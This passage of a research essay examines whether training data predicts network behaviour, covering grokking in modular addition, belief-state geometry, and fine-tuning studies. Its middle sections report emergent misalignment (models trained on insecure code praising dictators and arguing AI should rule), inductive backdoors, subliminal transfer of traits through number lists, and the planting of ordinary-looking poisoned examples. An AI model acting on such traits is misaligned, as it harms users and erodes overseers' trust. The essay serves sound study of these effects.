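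The formula also produces long plateaus followed by fast improvement, although neither the data nor the optimiser changes suddenly. To test whether real training follows these curves, Saxe and colleagues trained networks on 32 inputs, each with 1,000 features generated from a five-level family tree. Linear networks that started from small random weights stayed close to the formula, and so did a network with nonlinear units. They warned that the nonlinear match was "likely to be problem dependent".

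The data don't determine each layer's weights. In the smallest version of the network, y = v·w·x, data from y = 3x fix only the product of v and w. Gradient descent with very small steps keeps v² − w² constant, much as it kept the difference between the weights constant in the earlier two-weight example. If both weights start at 0.1, they both end at about 1.73. If v starts at 2.83 and w at 0, they end at 3 and 1. Weight decay would again favour equal weights.

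But weight decay would not determine what each hidden neuron does. With two hidden neurons, each can carry one mode, or both can carry a mixture of the two modes, and the outputs and the sum of squared weights are the same either way. Someone with the data could therefore predict the network's answers throughout training without knowing what a particular neuron would respond to.

### Addition on a circle

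Linear networks can't learn most interesting tasks. The nonlinear networks researchers understand best do modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, where 10 + 3 = 1. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, where sums wrap around to 0 at 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest.

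These networks show a behaviour called grokking. Early in training, they get every training pair right but still fail on unseen pairs. After about 10,000 passes through the data, their test accuracy climbs to nearly 100%.

Nanda and colleagues worked out the algorithm from the trained weights. The network turns each number a into an angle, 2πka/113, for a few whole numbers k called frequencies. With k = 1, the numbers 0 to 112 go round a circle once in order. With k = 14, each step from one number to the next moves 14 places round the circle. The network stores the sine and cosine of each angle, and its attention heads and neurons combine them using identities from school trigonometry, such as

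cos(x + y) = cos x · cos y − sin x · sin y

This gives the sine and cosine of the summed angle. For each possible answer c, the output layer rotates the result back by c's angle and computes cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.

One frequency is not enough, because some wrong answers score almost as well as the right one. An answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998 with k = 14 but −0.990 with k = 35, so adding the two scores rules it out. An answer that is off by 16 scores well with both, but badly with k = 52. The network used frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

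It's easy to see patterns in a large table of numbers, so Nanda and colleagues tested the explanation by altering the network. They replaced 433 of its 512 neurons with the trigonometric formulas the explanation assigns to them, and the loss rose by only 3%. When they kept only the five frequencies in the output, the loss fell by 70%, which suggests the rest was noise. When they removed the ten directions in the neurons' activations that carry the sines and cosines, the loss rose to 5.27, higher than the 4.73 from guessing uniformly.

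Knowing the algorithm also let them study how grokking happens. Throughout training, they measured how well the network did using only the five frequencies, and how well it did on the training pairs with those frequencies removed. It memorised the training pairs in the first 1,400 passes. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400 it came to rely on the five frequencies, although its test loss hardly moved. Weight decay then removed the memorised answers, and test performance jumped. Without weight decay or another form of regularisation, the networks didn't grok.

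Four more runs with different seeds learned the same algorithm with different frequencies. One used 2, 9, 19 and 31, and another used 40, 44 and 53.

### Why a circle?

Reading the weights shows that the network uses waves, but it doesn't explain why, because many other sets of weights also add correctly. Morwani, Edelman and colleagues derived the waves from the loss in *Feature emergence via margin maximization* (2023).

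Once a network gets every pair right, it can keep lowering the usual loss for such tasks by scaling up its weights, so the loss alone does not determine a single network. A small penalty on the size of the weights changes this. The margin for a pair is the gap between the score of the right answer and the score of the best wrong answer, and a network's margin is its smallest gap over all pairs. Morwani and colleagues used an earlier theorem showing that as the penalty shrinks towards zero, the networks with the lowest penalised loss approach the largest margin possible for their size. This turns the question about training into a pencil-and-paper problem of finding the weights of a fixed total size that give the largest margin.

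They solved it for a simplified network without attention. Each neuron adds a weight for the first number to a weight for the second, squares the sum, and uses the result to raise or lower the score of every possible answer. Squaring the sum produces the product of the two weights, which the trigonometric identities need.

Any list of weights, one for each number, is a mixture of waves of different frequencies. Morwani and colleagues showed that a neuron's contribution to the average margin is a sum over frequencies. Each term is the product of the amounts of that frequency in the weights for the first number, the second number and the answer. The size limit applies to the sum of the squares of these amounts. If a neuron divides that sum evenly among four frequencies, each amount is halved and each product is an eighth as large, so the four products add up to half of what one frequency would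 give. The best neurons therefore use a single frequency.

The best network as a whole must use every frequency. To get the largest margin on every pair of inputs, it has to give all the wrong answers the same score, and only a combination of waves of every frequency can be high for one answer and equal for all the others. For addition modulo 113, the theorem applies to networks with at least 448 neurons and predicts that the best one uses all 56 frequencies.

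Nanda and colleagues had found five frequencies. The networks differ in several ways, because Morwani and colleagues assumed squared activations, a particular way of measuring the size of the weights, and a training set that contains every pair. In their experiments modulo 71, networks that met these assumptions had neurons with almost exactly one frequency each. With an ordinary weight penalty and ReLU, the more common activation function, which replaces negative values with zero, one frequency accounted for about 90% of the sum of a typical neuron's squared weights.

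They also constructed a network that adds correctly without concentrating on single frequencies, and its margin is smaller. The smaller margin explains why training doesn't produce the alternatives, which can't be learned by reading one network. But they set out to explain the waves that Nanda and colleagues had already found, so this derivation doesn't show that anyone could have discovered the algorithm from the data.

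### Clocks and pizzas

The derivation also leaves out attention, which affects the algorithm. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks to add modulo 59 and found two main ways of using the circle. One, which they call the clock, is the algorithm that Nanda and colleagues found. It adds the two angles by multiplying sines and cosines, which attention makes possible.

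The other algorithm, the pizza, takes the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle. On a 12-hour dial, the midpoint of 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 2, and the midpoint of 7 and 9 lies in the opposite direction, towards 8. Both pairs add up to 4, and both midpoints lie on the same line through the centre. Each possible answer has its own line, so the network only has to find the line nearest the midpoint. This mainly takes absolute values, which ReLU layers compute easily.

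The pizza algorithm has trouble with numbers on opposite sides of the dial. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. Networks make up for this by using several circles with different frequencies. In one pizza network, a single circle gave the right answer for 32.8% of pairs, and three circles together did so for 91.4%.

Zhong and colleagues then varied the strength of attention from none to full. Networks mostly used the pizza algorithm when attention was weak and the clock when it was strong, and wider networks needed stronger attention to switch to the clock. Many networks used neither algorithm. Only 34.31% of the one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in clean circles, and the share was between 6% and 12% for those with two to four layers. Some of the others placed the numbers along a line or a more complicated curve.

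So the addition table does not determine the algorithm. The architecture determines much of what the table leaves open, and at least in this case the effect makes sense in hindsight, since each architecture favours the algorithm whose main operation it performs well.

In 2025 McCracken and colleagues argued that these are versions of one algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. The exact theorem recovers a number from its remainders. If a number below 15 leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3 and remainder 3 when divided by 5, it must be 8. In a network, each frequency gives something like a blurred remainder, which fits several possible answers, and combining several frequencies narrows these to one. McCracken and colleagues predicted that networks with trainable embeddings (learned lists of numbers that represent each input) or more than one hidden layer need only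 about as many frequencies as the logarithm of the modulus. This would explain why the transformers of Nanda and colleagues used three to five frequencies while the simpler networks of Morwani and colleagues used all of them.

Whether the clock and the pizza are the same algorithm depends on what someone wants to know. Their shared description explains why a few frequencies are enough. But predicting which sums a damaged or half-trained network will get wrong requires knowing which version it uses, because only the pizza has trouble with opposite numbers.

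### Which neuron gets which frequency

The theorem about margins describes where training ends but not how it gets there. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) claim to fully explain both for a network with one hidden layer. Their main experiments used 512 neurons, addition modulo 23, and a training set containing every pair of inputs.

Each neuron's random starting weights mix all 11 possible frequencies. For squared activations and small starting weights, He and colleagues proved that the frequencies in a neuron at first grow independently. How fast a frequency grows depends on its size and its phase, which is how far its wave is shifted. It grows fastest when the phase in the output weights is twice the phase in the input weights, and training pushes the phases towards this match. A frequency that begins larger and better matched pulls ahead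 exponentially and takes over the neuron. The researchers compare this to a lottery in which the starting weights are the tickets.

In the linear network of Saxe and colleagues, the data determined which mode won, because one was stronger than the other. The full addition table has no strongest frequency, because doubling every number modulo 23 turns each correct sum into another correct sum but rearranges the frequencies. The seed therefore has to determine which frequencies win.

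He and colleagues also found a flaw in the finished algorithm. Each neuron's output is skewed in its own way, and most of these errors cancel out when the outputs are combined. When the network adds x and y, however, it also gives some weight to 2x and 2y as answers. For 3 + 5, the highest score goes to 8, and scores about half as high go to 6 and 10. The answer is still right once the network's weights are large enough. To check the theory further, they replaced ReLU with other functions after training. As the theory predicts, the network kept perfect accuracy with the absolute value or the square and fell to chance with the cube.

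To study grokking, they trained on 75% of the pairs and found a stage of memorisation followed by two stages of generalisation. The loss and weight decay drive these stages, as in the account by Nanda and colleagues, but the total size of the weights was still growing when test loss began to fall. In the transformer, it had been shrinking since the end of memorisation. The timing found in one network may not carry over to another, even for the same task.

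Memana (2026), in *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition*, constructed cases in which a single neuron trained on the task does not end up with a single frequency, and showed that this persists under several variants of training. He disputes only that training always gives each neuron exactly one wave, not that waves appear. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, came closest to starting from the data alone. They expressed the main forces on the weights through conditional statistics of the training set. For modular addition, these statistics form a table in which each row is the previous row shifted by one place. Waves are the natural modes of any such table, as the two patterns were of the small table above, and each wave then grows nearly independently.

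Researchers first found the algorithm by opening the network, which also showed them the frequencies it actually used and let them watch the circuit grow before test accuracy improved. The derivations explained why and under what conditions the network uses waves, and they cover every network of a certain form rather than one trained example. Nanda and colleagues could not predict when a network would grok.

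### Predictions made before opening the network

There is a stronger case that research on hidden Markov processes predicted something new. A hidden Markov process produces symbols as it moves between states that nobody can see. For example, a process might have two states, X and Y. In state X it produces the letter A 90% of the time and B otherwise, and in state Y the percentages are reversed. After each letter, there is a 10% chance that it switches state.

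The best possible predictor tracks the probability that the source is in each state. If its estimate for X starts at 50%, an A raises it to 90%, or 82% after allowing for the chance that the source then switches state. With the same allowance, a second A raises it to 88%, while a B instead would lower it to 37%. This estimate, called the belief state, contains everything in the past that helps to predict the future.

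With three hidden states, a belief state is three percentages that add up to 100, so it can be drawn as a point in a triangle. For some sources, the points that different histories lead to form a fractal. In 2024 Shai and colleagues computed this fractal for a known source, then trained a small transformer to predict the source's next symbol. They fitted a linear map from the network's activations to the belief states and found the same fractal in the activations. In some cases it appeared in the last layer, and in others it was spread across several layers. The network also kept distinctions that matter only for later symbols, although it was trained only to predict the next one.

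They made this prediction from the data source and the task alone. It gives the shape of the representation but not its position among the network's activations, so they had to fit a map to find it. It also doesn't cover how the network computes the belief states. In 2025 Piotrowski and colleagues studied this for a family of three-state sources. The ideal method updates its estimate one symbol at a time, but attention reads all earlier symbols in parallel. After changing the method's equations to fit this constraint, they could predict the attention pattern and the embeddings in detail, so here too the prediction needed the architecture as well as the data.

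Realistic sources also have many parts. Five independent parts with three states each have 243 combinations, so a full belief state takes 242 numbers, whereas separate beliefs about each part take only 10. In 2026 Shai and colleagues reported that transformers learn separate beliefs when the parts are independent. Early in training, they tend to do so even when the parts are not independent, which makes their predictions somewhat less accurate. Knowing the ideal predictor would therefore not be enough to tell what a network represents, since training can produce an approximation that uses fewer numbers.

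### From word counts to maps

The hidden states behind ordinary text are unknown, but we can count how often words appear near each other. Word2vec, a method from 2013, uses this information to learn a list of numbers, or vector, for each word. In 2025 Karkada and colleagues exactly solved a close approximation of word2vec, calculating both the course of training and the final vectors from the corpus statistics and the training settings. The model learns one pattern at a time, like the linear network of Saxe and colleagues, and on Wikipedia the strongest patterns corresponded to recognisable topics.

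The following year, Karkada and colleagues used the same approach to explain why language models often arrange the months of the year in a circle. The seasons make a smaller example. Suppose that the association between two seasons in text depends only on how far apart they are in the year, with invented values of 2 for a season with itself, 1 for neighbours and 0 for opposites:

| | Spring | Summer | Autumn | Winter |
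|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Summer | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Autumn | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Winter | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The strongest mode, with strength 4, gives all four seasons the same value. The next two modes have strength 2. One sets spring against autumn and the other sets summer against winter. If we use these two modes as the axes of a map, spring is at (1, 0), summer at (0, 1), autumn at (−1, 0) and winter at (0, −1), in order around a circle. Each row of the table is the previous row shifted by one place, so the modes are waves for the same reason as in modular addition.

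Karkada and colleagues found this kind of regularity in real text for months, and related ones for years and places. They proved that these regularities produce the circle of months in word-vector models, a smooth curve for years, and directions that encode the latitude and longitude of cities. They found the same shapes in large language models. The shapes survived even when the researchers removed every sentence that mentioned two months together, probably because many other words also vary with the time of year. The proof covers only word-vector models, but the matching shapes are good evidence that the statistics of text also shape what large language models represent.

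### Beyond toy data

By late 2026 researchers could derive from the data and loss how linear networks train, the waves that appear in small networks that learn to add, and some of the geometry of models trained on text. They could not do the same for the algorithms of a large language model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability, still starts from the premise that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn".

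One obstacle is that nonlinear networks are hard to solve exactly. The review *Neural networks* (2023) describes the gold standard as an exact solution, including the error on new inputs, for networks of any depth trained on data of any structure. Most known exact solutions are for linear networks. *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) extends them to some ReLU networks by treating each network as a collection of linear modules, but these are still far from a transformer with billions of weights.

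The other obstacle is the complexity of the data. The addition table is perfectly symmetrical, the hidden Markov studies used sources that researchers had designed, and word vectors depend on little more than counts of word pairs. But a language model's training data contain arithmetic, gossip, source code and legal argument, and no short summary is likely to capture everything that a model could learn from them.

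Even where we can predict a shape from word statistics, we can't tell from them how the model uses it. In 2024 Engels and colleagues found circles for the months and the days of the week in two open language models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. Word statistics can explain why such circles exist. To find out whether the models calculate with them, for example to work out which month comes four months after November, Engels and colleagues had to change the activations on the circle and check the answers, which changed too.

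## Can you tell how a model will behave by reading its training data?

Nobody can yet derive a large language model's algorithm from its training data. Someone might still predict the model's behaviour by reading the data, much as a programmer can read a function and see that it deletes old files without knowing which machine instructions delete them.

Pretraining text is far too long for anyone to read, so fine-tuning is a fairer test of whether you can predict a model's behavior by reading its training data. A fine-tuning set may contain only a few thousand short examples, all of the same type, and one person can read them all.

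### Six thousand pieces of insecure code

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's chat model GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant supplies code with a security hole and doesn't mention it. Anyone reading these examples would expect the finished model to write insecure code, and it did. But when asked about things unrelated to programming, it also praised dictators, recommended crimes and argued that AI should rule over people. The original GPT-4o almost never did any of this.

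Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment, where "misaligned" means going against what a model's developers and users want. A journal version appeared in *Nature* in 2026. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the best-known rate, 20% misaligned answers, comes from eight questions that Betley and colleagues picked because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions they had fixed in advance, the rate was 6%. They found the effect by accident. Experts who answered a survey before publication had not expected it either, and that survey is the nearest thing to a direct test of whether people can predict a model's behaviour by reading such a training file.

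Betley and colleagues then rewrote the users' requests so that the users asked for insecure code and gave a good reason, such as teaching a computer security class. The code in the answers stayed the same, and the broad misalignment almost disappeared.

This makes sense in hindsight, because the original file shows an expert secretly harming people who trust them, while the edited file shows the same expert helping a teacher. Arguably, the data did specify the behaviour and people read them too narrowly, like a reviewer who checks every line of a program but misses its purpose.

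If so, the same file should have much the same effect on other models. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models on the insecure code and on a matching set of secure code, then had each one complete 240 unfinished sentences. One was about what the speaker would do to someone who had betrayed them. In the completions from DeepSeek-V3.1, a very large Chinese model, the speaker ended the friendship after the model was trained on secure code and went after the person with a gun after it was trained on insecure code. But only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B became reliably more misaligned with insecure code than with secure code. Three other models did so with one of the two random seeds, and seven did not.

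The outcome also depended on when training stopped. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the insecure-coding skill after 8 of 40 steps, but its answers to other prompts were not yet measurably worse than its twin's. By the end of training they were much worse.

Classroom requests may not reduce misalignment in every model either. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, trained a 14-billion-weight version of Qwen2.5 on both files. Across runs, the insecure code led to 1.8% to 5.2% misaligned answers, and the same code with an educational purpose led to 4.5% to 8.0%. This is weak evidence against the original comparison because it comes from one small model with low rates. Still, someone who had read both files and knew the GPT-4o result would have wrongly expected the educational version to produce less misalignment.

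Models with nearly the same overall rate could also differ widely in which behaviours had changed. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) found this in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, where they fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets known to cause the effect and scored eight behaviours separately, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). They trained each model only once on each dataset, so some of these differences may come from the random seed.

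### Reading the data with the model at hand

Still, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, predicted where the misalignment would show up before any fine-tuning took place. They fed the training examples into the original model and averaged the activations. Then they fed in 822 prompts, taken from real conversations, that a model could answer harmfully, and measured how far each prompt's activations were from that average. After fine-tuning, prompts closer to the average tended to draw more harmful answers. Over 12 combinations of model and dataset, the mean rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73, where −1 would mean that closer prompts always drew more harmful answers. Without fine-tuning, it was −0.07.

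The figure is somewhat inflated because it averages prompts in groups of up to 20 and comes from the layer that worked best. But the correlation held across many layers. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, a 2026 study, likewise found that a model's activations before fine-tuning could predict how misaligned its answers to particular prompts would be afterwards.

Li and colleagues also rewrote datasets without changing their content. For example, they turned bad medical advice into small functions that return the same advice, and turned the insecure code into conversations about coding. Misalignment on the usual test questions fell by 52.5% on average, though a person reading for meaning would consider the two versions equivalent. For the model, the conversational version of the medical advice is closer to the test questions, which are also conversational, but this doesn't explain why the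 insecure code lost much of its effect when made conversational.

*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found that the effect of training data also depends on what the model has already learned, which readers can't see in the file. In a set of artificial tasks, the effects of training on bad answers to one task spread further to the others if the model had already learned that task well.

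### Harmless examples

The examples need not be harmful. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on questions about art, music and books, paired with answers that expressed unusual tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. The models then gave more misaligned answers to unrelated questions. Training on popular tastes had no such effect.

In late 2025 Betley, Cocola and colleagues reported odder cases in *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to give outdated names for birds, and on other subjects it sometimes answered as if it were the nineteenth century, for instance naming the telegraph as a recent invention. In another experiment, they fine-tuned the model on 90 harmless personal facts that together match Hitler's biography, though none identifies him on its own, and it took on his persona.

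Someone who read either file as a whole might well spot the century or the man, but they couldn't tell how widely the model would apply what it learned. "Use old names for birds" and "answer as if it were the nineteenth century" both fit every example, just as counting and nesting both fitted the training strings of the bracket networks. People can also plant examples to change a model's behaviour, and they have good reason to make those examples look ordinary.

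### One added line

Tan and colleagues found that adding one sentence to their training examples was often enough to control what a model learned from them. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on short mathematics problems with the answers rewritten in Spanish and in capital letters, and the model then used Spanish and capitals even in ordinary conversation. They trained again on the same answers, but put the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" before every example. Without the instruction, the resulting model answered in English, often in capitals. Training with an instruction about capitals instead produced a model that answered in Spanish with ordinary capitalization.

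They call this inoculation prompting. Their explanation is that the instruction makes the Spanish unsurprising, so the optimiser changes the weights little to produce it. A calculation with invented numbers illustrates the size of the effect. When a language model gives the right next word a probability p, the loss on that word is −ln p, and the slope of the loss with respect to the word's raw score (the number the network converts into a probability) has size 1 − p.

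| Probability of the Spanish word | Loss | Size of the slope |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (no instruction) | 4.61 | 0.99 |
| 99% (after the instruction) | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The instruction makes the push towards Spanish 99 times smaller. It doesn't mention capitals, so they stay surprising and the model still learns to use them.

The same trick works on emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues added the line "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to datasets of insecure code, cheating on tests and other graded tasks, and unusual tastes. The rate of misaligned answers fell sharply for all three datasets, although someone who read that line thousands of times in a training file would probably expect a worse model. The models still wrote insecure code, cheated or had odd tastes. A similar-looking line describing the model only as writing code for users did not help. The educational requests of Betley and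 colleagues probably worked the same way, by explaining the insecure code in advance. However, telling an inoculated model "You write insecure code" could still bring out misaligned answers.

A definition at the top of a C file can also change the meaning of everything below it, so dependence on context doesn't disqualify training data as source code. But a C programmer can look up what the definition does, whereas the effect of an inoculation line depends on what the model already knows. Tan and colleagues trained a model to answer in capitals when told it was Alice and in Spanish when told it was Bob. Lines that relied on these associations worked as inoculations after that training but did nothing before it.

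### Traits in lists of numbers

Subliminal learning makes a model's behaviour even harder to predict by reading its training data. In a 2025 paper of that name, later published in *Nature*, Cloud, Le and colleagues told GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, that it loved owls. They had this model, the teacher, continue lists of numbers, and discarded any reply that contained anything else. They then fine-tuned a second copy of the model, the student, on the lists alone. The student named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from about 12% before fine-tuning.

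Misalignment spread in the same way, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Language models did not reliably detect the trait when asked to look for it in the numbers. Putting a large set of examples in a model's prompt, without training on them, did not pass on the trait.

In these experiments, the trait passed reliably only between models with the same origin. Numbers from GPT-4.1 nano did not affect an open Qwen model. Cloud and colleagues proved why a shared origin can matter. Their proof assumes that the teacher and student start from the same weights and that the teacher takes one small training step. A small step of training the student to copy the teacher, on any inputs, then cannot move the student away from the direction the teacher took.

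A network with three weights shows the idea. Its owl score is a·w and its number score is n·w, so both depend on w. All the weights start at 1. One training step of size 0.1 to raise the teacher's owl score increases a and w to 1.1, which also raises its number score. The student then trains only on the number score, until its score matches the teacher's.

| | w | a | n | Owl score | Number score |
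|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher before | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Teacher after | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1 | 1.21 | 1.1 |
| Student, same start | 1.049 | 1 | 1.049 | 1.049 | 1.1 |
| Student that starts with a = −1 | 1.049 | −1 | 1.049 | −1.049 | 1.1 |

The first student's owl score rises from 1 to 1.049, although it never trained on owls. The second student trains on the same numbers and fits them equally well, but its owl score falls from −1 to −1.049.

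Later work suggests that the role of the starting weights is less absolute. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) used small open models with public training histories so that they could change one shared property at a time. They compared each student with control students trained on numbers from a teacher without the preference. The results for the Pythia models with 160 million weights were as follows.

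| What teacher and student share | Students that beat every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (same model) | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

The preference transferred in every condition, even between Pythia and OLMo, a different model family. So shared starting weights aren't necessary, but they made a large difference in Pythia. They mattered less in OLMo, where sharing the pretraining text helped slightly more than sharing the weights. When Tang and colleagues trained students on the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word instead of on its number lists, same-model pairs had no consistent advantage. But those probabilities include some for animal names, and removing the names from the loss cut the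 transfer sharply.

Part of the signal in the number lists is how often certain numbers appear. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones, matching only how often the teacher had put each number first in a list. These lists still passed on between 40% and 92% of the preference in Pythia, and between 5% and 36% in OLMo. A reader who counted the numbers could therefore notice that some were unusually common, but could not tell from the counts that the preference was for owls.

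*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that saves computation by leaving the original weights alone and training a small set of extra ones. A setting called the rank limits how complicated the change can be. In their tests, the effect was strongest at intermediate ranks and vanished when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the opening instruction. A Qwen model fine-tuned on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when the test used the same opening instruction as the training, and in 12.9% when the test had no instruction. The original model's rate was 8.9%. Tang and colleagues did transfer a preference in Pythia while training all the weights, so LoRA can't be the whole explanation, but a developer may easily see the effect in one setup and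 miss it in another.

These results count against the claim that the data alone are the source code. The data seem more like a patch, a file that lists changes to an existing program. A patch makes sense only alongside the version it was written for. If the starting weights count as part of the training recipe, then the recipe does determine what the student learns. But for a fine-tuned model, those weights are the whole pretrained network, so the "source" would include billions of numbers that nobody can read.

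### Taking text out and putting it in

Readers can predict the effects of some other changes to the data much better, especially the removal of knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights. For some of them, they first used a list of suspect words and a trained classifier to remove documents about biology that could help someone make a weapon. These models did little better than guessing on tests of that knowledge, with no visible damage to their general abilities. The filtering also kept the knowledge out for up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text on the subject, over ten times as long as earlier safeguards added after pretraining.

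Anyone could have predicted this from the edited data, just as a programmer can search a program for calls to a payment service, find none, and conclude that it can't charge anyone. But the filtered models could still use the information when it appeared in their prompt. This kind of prediction also works best for precise facts, which a model can't easily piece together from other text. Removing every rude sentence wouldn't rule out a rude model, since the model could still form rude sentences from ordinary words.

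In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested the effect of data about behaviour, again on models with 6.9 billion weights. When they added invented documents in which AI systems behave well, the rate of misaligned choices on their test questions fell from 45% to 9%. Documents about badly behaved AI systems raised it. Both changes went in the direction a reader would expect, and they shrank but did not disappear after ordinary chat training. However, narrow harmful fine-tuning still caused emergent misalignment in every version, including the models trained on the good examples.

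Synthetic data lets researchers control the whole text. In their series *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) generated biographies of 100,000 invented people, pretrained small models on them, fine-tuned the models to answer questions about half of the people, and tested them on the other half. Models that saw a single biography of each person, with the facts in a fixed order, could recite the text but mostly failed the questions. Models that saw several biographies of each person, with different wording and order, answered nearly all the questions correctly. Someone who knew that this variation matters could have predicted both results by reading the data, while someone who only checked that a person's date of birth was there would often have been wrong to conclude that the model could supply it. Varying the biographies of only some people also made the models much better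 at answering questions about the rest.

Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis found a similar result for grammar in *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024). They studied which training sentences lead a small network to the correct rule for forming English questions, the rule that Zhao and colleagues also studied. Sentences with a clause in the middle, such as "The dog that can bark will sleep", lead the network to the correct rule. In these sentences, the main verb comes long after its subject. Sentences with the clause at the end, such as "The dog will chase the cat that can bark", tend to leave the network with a rule about word order. Counting the two types in the training data therefore predicts how the network will handle new sentences, although results for intermediate mixtures varied with the random seed.

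### Direction and amount

Knowing which way a change will push a model isn't enough to control the result, and Biderman and colleagues pose that control as an open problem. Suppose a developer wants an image generator to show women in each profession as often as official employment statistics record them. Matching those rates in the training pictures isn't enough, and the researchers know of no training method that reliably produces them in the generated images.

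One possible reason is that developers often use settings that favour the likelier output. Suppose 30% of the training pictures of a profession show women and the generator learns this share exactly. If a setting squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1, the share of women in the output falls to 0.09/(0.09 + 0.49), or about 16%. A developer who knew this could bring the share back to about 30% by putting women in 40% of the training pictures. Real generators have several distortions of this kind, some of which arise in training, and nobody has formulas for them.

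The predictions that hold up are mostly about what the data directly show or omit. A model won't know precise facts that are missing from its data, and it will usually copy a plain pattern on inputs like the ones it trained on. Adding more text of some kind usually moves behaviour the expected way. But how far a narrow lesson spreads depends on the model being trained, as does what it learns from a list of numbers. Methods that score the influence of single training examples can't predict this spread from the data alone, since they need a trained model. The distance measure of Li, Dai and colleagues comes closest to forecasting it, but needs the original model as well as the training file. Behaviour may become harder to predict from the data, because developers increasingly train models on the output of other models, and a person checking that output can only look for traits that show in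 the text.

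## Can a trained model be traced back to its training data?

When an ordinary program crashes, a debugger can usually show which line of source code was running. Data attribution is an attempt to do something similar for a misbehaving neural network by listing the training examples that caused the behaviour.

People who have only a network's weights are like a reverse engineer with a binary. They want to know what the network learned from, but have no list of candidates to choose among. Most outsiders are in this position because many companies publish a language model's weights but not its training data.

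### Deleting one example

The most direct way to find out how a training example affected a model is to delete it and retrain. Suppose the model is y = w·x and the training pairs are (1, 2), (2, 4) and (1, 5), where the third pair contradicts the first. Minimising half the sum of squared errors gives w = 15/6 = 2.5. Without the third pair, it gives w = 10/5 = 2.

Nobody can retrain a large network once for every example. The influence function, a tool from statistics that Koh and Liang applied to neural networks in 2017, estimates the result without retraining. Imagine that each example has a dial that multiplies its loss. The dial normally stands at 1, and turning it to 0 deletes the example. At the end of training, the slopes of all the examples' losses add up to zero, which is why the weights have stopped moving. Turning one dial by a small amount δ upsets the balance by δ·g, where g is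 the slope of that example's loss. The weights then have to move by some amount Δw that restores the balance. The Hessian, H, measures how much the total slope changes as the weights move, so H·Δw = −δ·g. Deleting an example means δ = −1, which gives

Δw ≈ H⁻¹g

To get the change in one of the network's outputs, multiply this by ∇f, the slope of that output with respect to the weights:

change in output ≈ ∇f · H⁻¹g

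For the three pairs, H is 1 + 4 + 1 = 6, and the slope of the third pair's loss is 2.5 − 5 = −2.5. The estimated change in w is −2.5/6, or about −0.42, which lowers w to about 2.08. The output for x = 3 is 3w, so its estimated value falls by 1.25, from 7.5 to 6.25. Retraining gives 6.

| Deleted pair | Estimated w | True w |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 2.58 | 2.6 |
| (2, 4) | 2.83 | 3.5 |
| (1, 5) | 2.08 | 2 |

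The estimate is good for the first and third pairs and poor for (2, 4). It is linear in the dial, but w is not. For example, with the third pair's dial at v, w = (10 + 5v)/(5 + v). The pair (2, 4) contributes four of the six units in the Hessian H, so deleting it changes H a great deal. In a large dataset each example contributes only a tiny share, so the error from this source is small unless someone deletes a large group.

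In the table, deleting (2, 4) changes w the most, although the pair is correct. Influence measures how much an example affects the model, so even with exact influence values, the person reading the list still has to decide whether the example is wrong.

The estimate is harder to make for neural networks. The derivation assumes that training ended at a single lowest point, but the earlier network with two weights has a whole line of perfect fits, so its Hessian has no inverse. Researchers usually add a small constant to the Hessian's diagonal to make it invertible, and the answer then depends on the constant. The Hessian would also have about 15 quadrillion entries for the version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights, so every practical method approximates it.

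### Adding up every push

Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, connected a model's outputs to its training examples in another way. A kernel machine is an older kind of learning program that stores training examples and uses a function called the kernel to measure how similar each one is to a new input. Its output is a weighted sum of these similarities.

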